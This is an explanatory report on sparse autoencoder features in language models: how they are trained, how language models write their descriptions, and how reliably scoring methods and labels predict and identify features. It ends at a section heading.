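# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Their Descriptions: Can a Feature Be Recovered from Its Name, and Is It a Real Unit of the Model?

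## What sparse autoencoder features are and how they get their names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into simpler parts called features. A big SAE has millions of features, too many to study one by one, so most people encounter a feature through a short description, such as "plural nouns" or "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", usually written by another language model. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its output, and it has spread quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of it. Researchers now use the descriptions to search for features, to choose which ones to adjust, and to explain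 what a model did. How far these uses are justified depends on what a feature is and where its description came from.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's activation vector, and later layers compute with that list. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

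The usual explanation is superposition. If the network represents each property as a direction in the space of activation vectors, a token with two properties gets the sum of two vectors. A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more properties than it has dimensions, but with some interference, because the presence of one property looks like faint traces of several others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that this interference does little harm when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two rare properties seldom occur together.

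They also produced the effect on purpose. Their network compressed a list of property values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilt the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five properties, two dimensions and dense data, the network stored the two most important properties at right angles and dropped the other three. As the data became sparser, it began to store more of them along overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity, because it could not filter out the small errors that overlap causes.

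Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one property, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two. Training will therefore push the neuron to fire for two properties, even though no directions overlap.

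Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for a property that the network represents. From here on, this report uses it for one entry in an SAE's dictionary. Using the same word for both tends to hide the substantive question of whether they are the same thing.

### What the autoencoder computes

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. An SAE is an attempt to learn the list. The version below comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Let x be an activation vector and F the number of features. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

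$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The dictionary is the full set of F features. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the biases bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ so as to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

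$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum after it penalizes feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the squared error. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

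An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one token. There are several ways to keep it low. TopK, a common design described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, has no sparsity penalty and zeroes all but the K largest activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active features directly.

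Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million features, with an L0 below 300. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Whatever a reconstruction misses belongs to no feature and so has no description. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

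Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is weaker than some other algorithms for finding sparse decompositions. They worried that a stronger algorithm might extract structure from the activations that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's single encoder layer resembles the model's own layers, so its powers should be similar. This makes it more plausible that the model can use what the SAE finds, but does not show that the model does use it.

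### One token in numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features, whose decoder directions are d₁ = (0.8, 0.6), d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, −1), each of length 1. The encoder weights equal these directions, every encoder bias is −0.2, c = 0 and λ = 0.1. The second neuron rises by 0.6 for each unit of either d₁ or d₂, so anyone who looked at that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

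Suppose the token "dogs" has the activation vector (1.7, 1.4). The encoder computes 0.8 × 1.7 + 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.2 = 2.0 for feature 1, −0.72 for feature 2 and −1.6 for feature 3. The ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). This differs from the original by (0.1, 0.2), a squared error of 0.05. The sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, so the token's loss is 0.25.

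Now let the next token's vector be d₁ + d₂ = (0, 1.2). The two directions are not quite at right angles (their dot product is −0.28), so they interfere slightly, and the encoder computes 0.72 for each instead of 1. Adding the bias lowers this to 0.52. Two features are active on this token and one was active on "dogs", so the average L0 over the two tokens is 1.5.

The SAE gives feature 1 an index number, a direction and a record of how strongly it fired on which tokens. Nothing in these calculations connects the feature with dogs, animals or plurals.

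### How a feature gets its description

The loss has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none for readability. Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for what they care about, though they found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain features people could interpret. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory, easily measured quantity for judging whether training had worked, so they used a mixture of signs, including inspecting the features by hand. A feature's description therefore comes afterwards, from a separate procedure with its own choices.

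Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a version of that procedure that many others have followed. They ran the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fired, marked the tokens it fired on and listed how strongly it fired on each. They then gave the excerpts to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and asked for a short interpretation. One feature fired on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. At their prices, a million descriptions would cost $200.

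Each step affects the resulting description. A feature that rarely fires on the corpus gives the describing model few examples to work from, and in one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features in an average layer never fired on the sample. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the excerpts with the strongest activations often produces concise, specific descriptions that don't fit the weaker ones, while drawing excerpts evenly from every level of strength can produce descriptions too broad to be informative. A description based only on the text where a feature fires can also miss the feature's effect on the output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs.

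The finished descriptions go into a database. The best known is Neuronpedia, an open-source site where anyone can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by how similar their descriptions are to a query. Neuronpedia has several methods for generating descriptions. One of them, *np_max-act-logits*, shows the describing model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Even with the same method, the choice of describing model can change the description. For one feature of Gemma 2 2B, whose sample text contains the phrase "non-consecutively included", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con", a string of letters, and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", a subject area. A person searching for either label would expect quite different features.

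Some researchers have tried to improve how features are described. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose rival descriptions and test them on prompts written for the purpose. They report that this produces better descriptions than a single pass. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free prose with a small structured language. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent. Both methods still describe features only after training has fixed them.

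### Three questions about a described feature

A feature's description should let a person or model predict where the feature will be active in new text. The standard scores measure whether it does.

One test of a description is whether a reader with the whole dictionary can use it to find the one feature it describes. A true description can fail this test if it also fits other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that 101 of the 722 features in a hand-annotated collection had the label "plural nouns".

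A feature may be a unit of the model's own computation, or it may be a product of the method, resulting from the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, or regularities in the text that the model only passes along. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they do not take a side. Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish a feature's meaning from its role in the model's mechanism, and point out that success with one does not, by definition, imply success with the other.

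The two questions can have different answers in a very simple case. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with only a few features, many of these fired on a single token each, and seemingly on every occurrence of it. One such token was " P", a capital P at the start of a word, as in "Pattern". Anyone given the description "the token P at the start of a word" can predict that feature's activity almost without error.

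A larger dictionary, however, contained a group of features that fire on this token, each in different contexts and with different effects on the model's predictions. A reader given only the description "the token P at the start of a word" could not tell which of these features was meant. The description may well have been unique in the small dictionary, but only because that dictionary had no room for the others.

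Bricken and colleagues don't think the model computes with a single " P" feature either. The model could get the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow " P", without using any of this layer's capacity. They conclude that the small dictionary had merged several more specific features into one. This is an inference from what would be useful for the model to learn, and it can be disputed. But they also ran a relevant control, training an SAE on a network made by shuffling the entries of the trained model's weight matrices. Many single-token features appeared there too, including ones for "span" and "file", and a one-token description would fit those just as well.

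## Does a description predict when its feature is active?

To test whether a description predicts its feature's activity, researchers record the feature's activation on each token of a set of excerpts. They then give a second language model, the judge, the description and the excerpts without the activations, and measure how well it can reconstruct the activations. Methods differ in what the judge must reconstruct and which excerpts it sees.

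### How the scoring methods work

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first method, simulation, in 2023 for single neurons of the language model GPT-2. As Paulo and colleagues describe it, the judge reads a description and an excerpt, then predicts how strongly the neuron or feature is active on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 0 get a perfect score because correlation ignores scale, but predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 1 get 0.58 because of the false alarm on the last token.

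Features are inactive on most text, so random excerpts alone would give the judge almost no activations to predict. The usual test set therefore mixes random excerpts with those that activate the feature most strongly.

Paulo and colleagues argued that simulation misdirects effort. They estimated that less than 0.01 percent of the contexts that matter for judging an SAE feature's description activate the feature. A description therefore mainly needs to tell us whether a given text activates the feature, and they proposed several tests of this that take less compute than simulation.

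In detection, the judge reads each excerpt and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. Embedding scoring replaces the judge with an encoder, a small model that turns text into vectors. The excerpts are ranked by how similar their vectors are to the description's, and the score is the probability that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one.

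Detection and fuzzing can disagree in a useful way. For example, a feature might fire on "of" only in legal citations, but be described as just "the word 'of'". Fuzzing will give this description a good score because the marked tokens fit it, but detection will give it a poor one because nearly every excerpt contains an "of".

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions matched the texts that activated their features. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with these ratings. The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, except for embedding scoring.

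| Method | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation strength on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether an excerpt activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Similarity of description and excerpt | $50 | 0.32 |

### A detection score worked by hand

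The numbers in this example are invented. A feature fires on the names of dog breeds, and its description is "dogs". The judge receives 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 random excerpts that do not. It answers yes to 90 of the activating excerpts, missing ten that name obscure breeds. It also answers yes to two of the random excerpts, which mention dogs but no breed.

Recall is the share of activating excerpts that the judge finds, here 90/100 = 0.90. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct, here 90/92, or about 0.98. The detection score, if we take it as plain accuracy, is (90 + 98)/200 = 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The description scores very well even though it omits that the feature is about breeds.

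Suppose the same description is applied to ordinary text, where the feature fires in 100 of 100,000 excerpts. At the same rates, the judge answers yes to 90 of those 100 and to 2 percent of the remaining 99,900, which is 1,998. Precision drops to 90/2,088, or about 0.04, so about 24 of every 25 predictions that the feature fires would be wrong.

The choice of non-activating excerpts matters just as much. If all 100 were about dogs in general, the judge might answer yes to 95, and its accuracy would fall to (90 + 5)/200 = 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Recall is 0.90 in all three cases, so a score that depends mainly on recall would not show these differences.

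### Evidence that descriptions carry information

Descriptions predict to some extent when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of more than 500 features, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature. They took ten of the activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Descriptions of SAE features scored well above descriptions of neurons. The gap narrowed but did not close when they made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token. Descriptions written by a person scored about the same as those written by Llama or Claude.

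Scores vary widely between features. Paulo and colleagues report a detection score of 0.95 and a fuzzing score of 0.88 for a feature described as third-person feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence. Another feature scores 0.68 and 0.56. Its description includes nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, so it covers a large part of English and unsurprisingly predicts little.

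Templeton and colleagues also compared features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a language model rate how strongly each excerpt expressed a feature's description, then compared the ratings with the feature's activations. They concluded that features are significantly more interpretable than neurons. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *FADE* that this finding relies heavily on qualitative analysis.

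All of this depends on how accurate the judge is. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, compared GPT-5-mini's answers as a judge with those of human annotators. They matched 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the more reliable measure, since a high match rate is easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. Still, the judge does not seem to be the weakest part of the procedure.

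### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A description can wrongly include text that doesn't activate the feature or miss text that does, and the choice of test excerpts can hide either error. Descriptions written only from the strongest examples are better at ruling out non-activating text. But when Paulo and colleagues scored each tenth of the activation range separately, the accuracy of these descriptions fell most steeply towards the weak end. Testing them only on the strongest examples would not reveal this drop.

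Overbroad descriptions are harder to catch. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn of an illusion of interpretability: a pattern that people quickly recognise in a feature's examples may be too general, with good recall but poor precision. They note that the simulation score of Bills and colleagues depends disproportionately on recall. They expect the problem to worsen in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Measuring precision properly would have taken too much compute, because the judge would have had to read a great deal of text on which the feature is inactive.

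*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of how this bias arises. A feature fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the describing model will probably leave the condition out. The excerpts used for scoring come from the same dataset, so the incomplete description gets a perfect score.

The same paper reports an informal measurement of this problem. Language models turned a subset of the descriptions into regular expressions (text patterns that a computer can match exactly), which served as the ground truth for precision and recall. About half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 99.5 out of 100. The other half showed the recall bias to varying degrees. The check is rough, and it suits features tied to particular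 strings much better than features tied to a topic or a tone.

Better negatives would improve the test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature on up to 50 activating excerpts, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 more where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. The last group resembles the dog excerpts in the worked example. It also brings the test closer to a discrimination score, which measures whether a description separates a feature from a similar one.

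### Four measures in place of one

Puri and colleagues tried to separate these failures by giving each description four scores.

The first is clarity. A language model writes new texts from the description, and the researchers run these and random natural texts through the model under study. If we pair written texts with random ones, P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more. Clarity is |2P − 1|, so it is 0 if the two groups' activations are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate completely.

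The second, responsiveness, uses only natural text. A language model rates excerpts from across the feature's activation range as 0, 1 or 2, according to how clearly they express the description. The researchers discard the 1s and use the same formula to compare the activations of the 0s and 2s.

Purity uses the same rated excerpts to check whether strong activations belong to the described concept alone. The excerpts are sorted from the strongest activation down, and purity is the average precision:

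$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here p_j and r_j are the precision and recall of the rule "activation above threshold j means the concept is present". For example, if the first, second and fourth of four excerpts express the concept, the precision at those three points is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is their mean, about 0.92.

The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the model's output after someone changes the feature's activation. This needs a separate test from predicting when the feature is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues studied faithfulness for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), and Paulo and colleagues cite them for the finding that existing scores do not accurately capture how well an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. For example, the feature for words about reputation has a detection score of only 0.6,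 although its effect is clearer than its inputs.

One feature in *FADE* shows why the measures need to be separate. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", and its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity are both high because the natural excerpts that activate it contain the word "belt". But clarity is low, presumably because a language model asked to write about belts will write about clothing, which does not activate the feature.

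Puri and colleagues also applied these measures to descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model that other researchers had tuned for simulation. They compared the 10 percent with the highest simulation scores against the whole sample. Clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better in the top group, and purity was worse, so choosing by simulation score would not have favoured neurons that respond to one thing.

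With one version of the describing prompt, SAE features of Gemma 2 2B averaged higher than neurons on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). The descriptions of SAE features are often close to the truth but not exact enough for someone to write text that activates the feature. This qualifies the advantage of SAE features over neurons in the detection and fuzzing scores.

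Studies disagree about how dictionary size affects description scores. When Puri and colleagues moved from 16,000 to 65,000 features, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. For descriptions taken from Neuronpedia, clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores in larger dictionaries. The two results may be compatible. A narrow feature needs a more exact description, which Puri and colleagues suspect describing models have trouble providing. But a random excerpt is unlikely to resemble a narrow feature's examples, so the judge can easily reject it even with a loose description. If that is the explanation, the higher detection scores in larger dictionaries are only weak evidence that the descriptions are more precise.

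### Features that stay silent on matching text

When a text fits the description but the feature does not fire, the description may be wrong, or it may fairly describe the examples while the feature responds unreliably to similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two possibilities by testing features without using their descriptions. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

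They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed their filters, and 1,347 of those had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these high-scoring features fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

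Tian and colleagues had human annotators check whether the new texts were poor imitations of a feature's real examples. The annotators saw the real examples next to one more text, without knowing where that text came from. They judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated. So these features fail to activate on texts that people would put in the same group.

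Larger dictionaries again do worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It fell in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested. One known cause is feature absorption. For instance, a feature for mathematics may fail to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely and features that stopped firing when the excerpt was cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed up to 79 percent of the sample in the million-feature dictionaries. The results therefore describe common features with fairly local triggers, and the study doesn't show how well descriptions would predict the rest.

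In an early trial in the same work, Tian and colleagues added an automated description to the prompt, next to the examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. The examples evidently contained information that the description left out or even obscured. A feature may therefore be recognisable from its examples but hard to put into words, and a low score for its description would then be evidence against the description, but not against the feature. Later work by Paulo and Belrose takes a similar approach, evaluating the interpretability of SAEs without using explanations.

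### How much of a score comes from the test

A judge could also score highly for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3 percent of them the peak is on the middle token. That token is nearly always marked in the activating examples and almost never marked in the non-activating ones.

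Chen scored a rule that uses neither the description nor the words and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. On the same items, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and the language models that had served as judges reached 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating examples answered correctly and the share of non-activating examples answered correctly.

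This comparison depends on which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia does not store that information, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code, inferring which version had been used. If the marks on the non-activating examples were placed randomly, the rule's average would be 0.880, and it would not beat the judges on significantly more runs than it lost. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, and it reached 0.969. Non-activating examples have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9.

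A short proof gives the limit for all such rules. If a rule sees only the marks, then

$$BA \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$$

where BA is its balanced accuracy and TV is the total variation distance between the marks on activating and non-activating examples. This distance is 0 if the two sets of marks follow the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide. Drawing the marks for both kinds of example from one distribution would therefore hold every such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

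Simulation has a related weakness, because much of a score can come from telling strongly active excerpts apart from the rest, without any idea of which tokens matter. In OpenAI's published data, the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first for every neuron. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on those five and none on the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule.

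The judges on Neuronpedia showed little sign of following the position of the marks. Eleven activating examples had no mark on the middle token, and each of the three judges tested still answered yes to nine or ten of them. They also rejected all five non-activating examples that had a mark in the middle. These samples are tiny, and the judges may still have used the number of marks. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 on these items is weak evidence about a description, because the rules score higher without using the description.

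Chen then built a cleaner simulation test, cutting 64-token windows from natural web text at random positions so that the peak activation could be anywhere in the window. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations. The correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features, and the best rule based on a fixed position reached 0.015. Jev's makers have not disclosed how it works or what data they trained it on, but the results were similar with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.194 for real descriptions and 0.019 for shuffled ones.

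This is the clearest evidence in the section that descriptions predict their own features. The real description beat the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features, and most of Jev's score came from picking out tokens within a window. However, a correlation of 0.331 means a linear function of the predictions would account for only about 11 percent of the variance in activation. Jev's average was higher on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, at 0.478, but Chen does not attribute the whole difference to the position of the peak because the windows also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text.

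### Whether the same features come out on top

People often use scores to choose features to study or adjust, so the ranking of features matters as well as the average. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

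$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Values below 0.5 count as poor and values above 0.75 as good. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested, with these results:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The text corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
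| The wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A feature's score depends heavily on the choice of examples and very little on the wording. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another draw from the same corpus. The rankings also changed between two general collections of web text. A change is less surprising when the corpora differ in content, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. These changes don't appear in the mean detection scores, which on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora.

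Across all the scores, these choices together explained more of the variance than the design of the SAE did, so a small difference in average score between two published SAEs may reflect how their creators ran the test. However, the study used only 320,000 tokens from each corpus (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A sparse feature has few activating examples in a sample that small, which probably makes each draw noisier. Chen, who kept the descriptions fixed, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between features' scores on stored excerpts and on natural windows. Rankings can therefore stay fairly similar under some changes to the test, but a single score from one small draw is still a poor reason to pick one feature over another.

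Fuzzing did worst, with its intraclass correlation falling to between 0.24 and 0.27 even when descriptions were only reworded. Yet it had the highest correlation with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. These results are in some tension, although a score can agree with human ratings across a set of descriptions and still vary too much to use for individual ones.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

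A low score does not show whether the fault lies with the feature or with its description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for deciding this and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples and three descriptions by different language models, and each description had detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Three researchers with experience in interpretability used the tool to put every feature into one of five categories:

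- Well-explained: the descriptions capture what the examples have in common.
- Missed syntax: the descriptions leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix.
- Missed context: the descriptions leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern to describe.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line.

The description is at fault when it misses syntax or context. Rewriting it will not fix noisy activation or incoherent splitting, because those are faults in the SAE.

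The experts could not inspect all 16,384 features in two hours, so each assigned a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 of them, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Overall, 45 to 51 percent of the features were classified as well-explained and 43 to 46 percent as noisy. All three experts found noisy activation to be the main failure. If they are right, better models for writing descriptions would fix only a small part of the problem.

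These percentages are uncertain. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories and has a maximum of 1. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the reference set contains unusually many difficult cases. Among the features whose final category was set by hand, 18 to 24 percent were noisy, about half the share in the totals. This estimate is also biased, because the tool steered the experts towards particular features.

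Kim and colleagues also sorted the features automatically, using fixed thresholds on the scores and on the similarity between decoder directions. This method found only 10 percent of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58 percent of them as well-explained, while the experts found between 67 and 87 percent. The difference is partly due to a lenient cut-off. A feature could pass with an average score of 0.35, although random guessing would give about 0.5. A stricter cut-off would stop more of the noisy features but also reject more of the good ones. The experts made little use of the scores. One disregarded them, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and the third consulted them but kept the original judgment every time.

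Incoherent splitting was rare, with the experts' totals ranging from 18 to 57 features, but scoring each description on its own could not have revealed it. One expert found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". The first seemed to cover every word with that prefix except "state". Both descriptions matched their features' examples, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.

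## Does a description single out one feature?

The expert who noticed the boundary between "state" and the other words in "sta" was comparing two features, but someone who has only a description must choose among all the features in the dictionary. We can measure the difficulty of that choice in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. A description that carries 10 of those bits leaves about 2⁴ = 16 possible features. Identifying one of the roughly 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would take about 25 bits.

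McCann uses the term "descriptive collision" for several distinct features having the same description, the reverse of polysemanticity. Every description in a collision can be true. Collisions can arise from the way the description task is defined. *SAGE* (2025), a method in which an AI agent writes and tests descriptions, defines the task as finding a text that accurately describes the inputs that activate a given feature. The text does not have to fit that feature alone.

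### How much a label narrows the search

Suppose we pick one of N features at random, with equal chances. Before we read its label, our uncertainty is log₂ N bits. If nₐ features have the label a, reading that label leaves nₐ candidates, or log₂ nₐ bits. Label a comes up with probability nₐ/N, so the average uncertainty after reading is the sum of (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ over all labels. The information in the labels is the difference between the two:

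$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

This is the mutual information between the feature F and its label A. It reaches log₂ N when every feature has its own label and is zero when all features share one label.

In a set of eight features, four might share the label "plural nouns", two might share "she", and the other two might each have their own label. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels provide 1.75 of the 3 bits needed to identify a feature. A reader who knows which features have each label and guesses at random among them will be right a quarter of the time for the first four features, half the time for the next two and always for the last two. The average success rate is (4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ + 2 × 1)/8 = 4/8. Each label adds 1 to the sum in brackets, so the success rate always equals the number of distinct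 labels divided by the number of features, which is the best that any strategy using only the label can achieve.

The formula counts strings and ignores what they mean. If we labelled each feature with its index number, the labels would have enough bits to distinguish every feature, but a reader would learn nothing about the features from them. The bit count is therefore an upper limit on how well a description identifies its feature.

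### The count on 722 labelled features

McCann applied the formula to human-written labels for features of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The labels come from the data released with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Labelled features | 722 |
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Features that share a label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features that share a label with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
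| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Bits needed to name a feature | 9.50 |
| Bits the label carries | 6.65 (70.0%) |

Of the 2.85 missing bits, 1.62 are missing because there are only 235 labels, which could have carried at most log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits even if annotators had used them all equally often. The other 1.23 are missing because some labels are far more common than others. The ten most common cover 38.9 percent of the features.

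A reader who guesses at random within the right group would find the right feature 32.5 percent of the time (235/722). McCann also reports a mean group size of 3.07, but this understates the problem because it averages over labels, more than half of which apply to a single feature. A randomly chosen feature is much more likely to belong to a large group than a randomly chosen label is to name one. From the published sizes of the fifteen largest groups and the number of labels used only once, we can calculate that the average feature is in a group of about 22, including itself.

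Part of the problem is that the labels are short, averaging 2.98 words, and 73 percent have three words or fewer. The annotators sometimes knew more than they put in the label. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes qualify the label with a word such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra in one case, scientific contexts in another, and elsewhere that the feature predicts "are" and "were". Longer labels would have distinguished some of the features that share a label.

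### What the count can and cannot support

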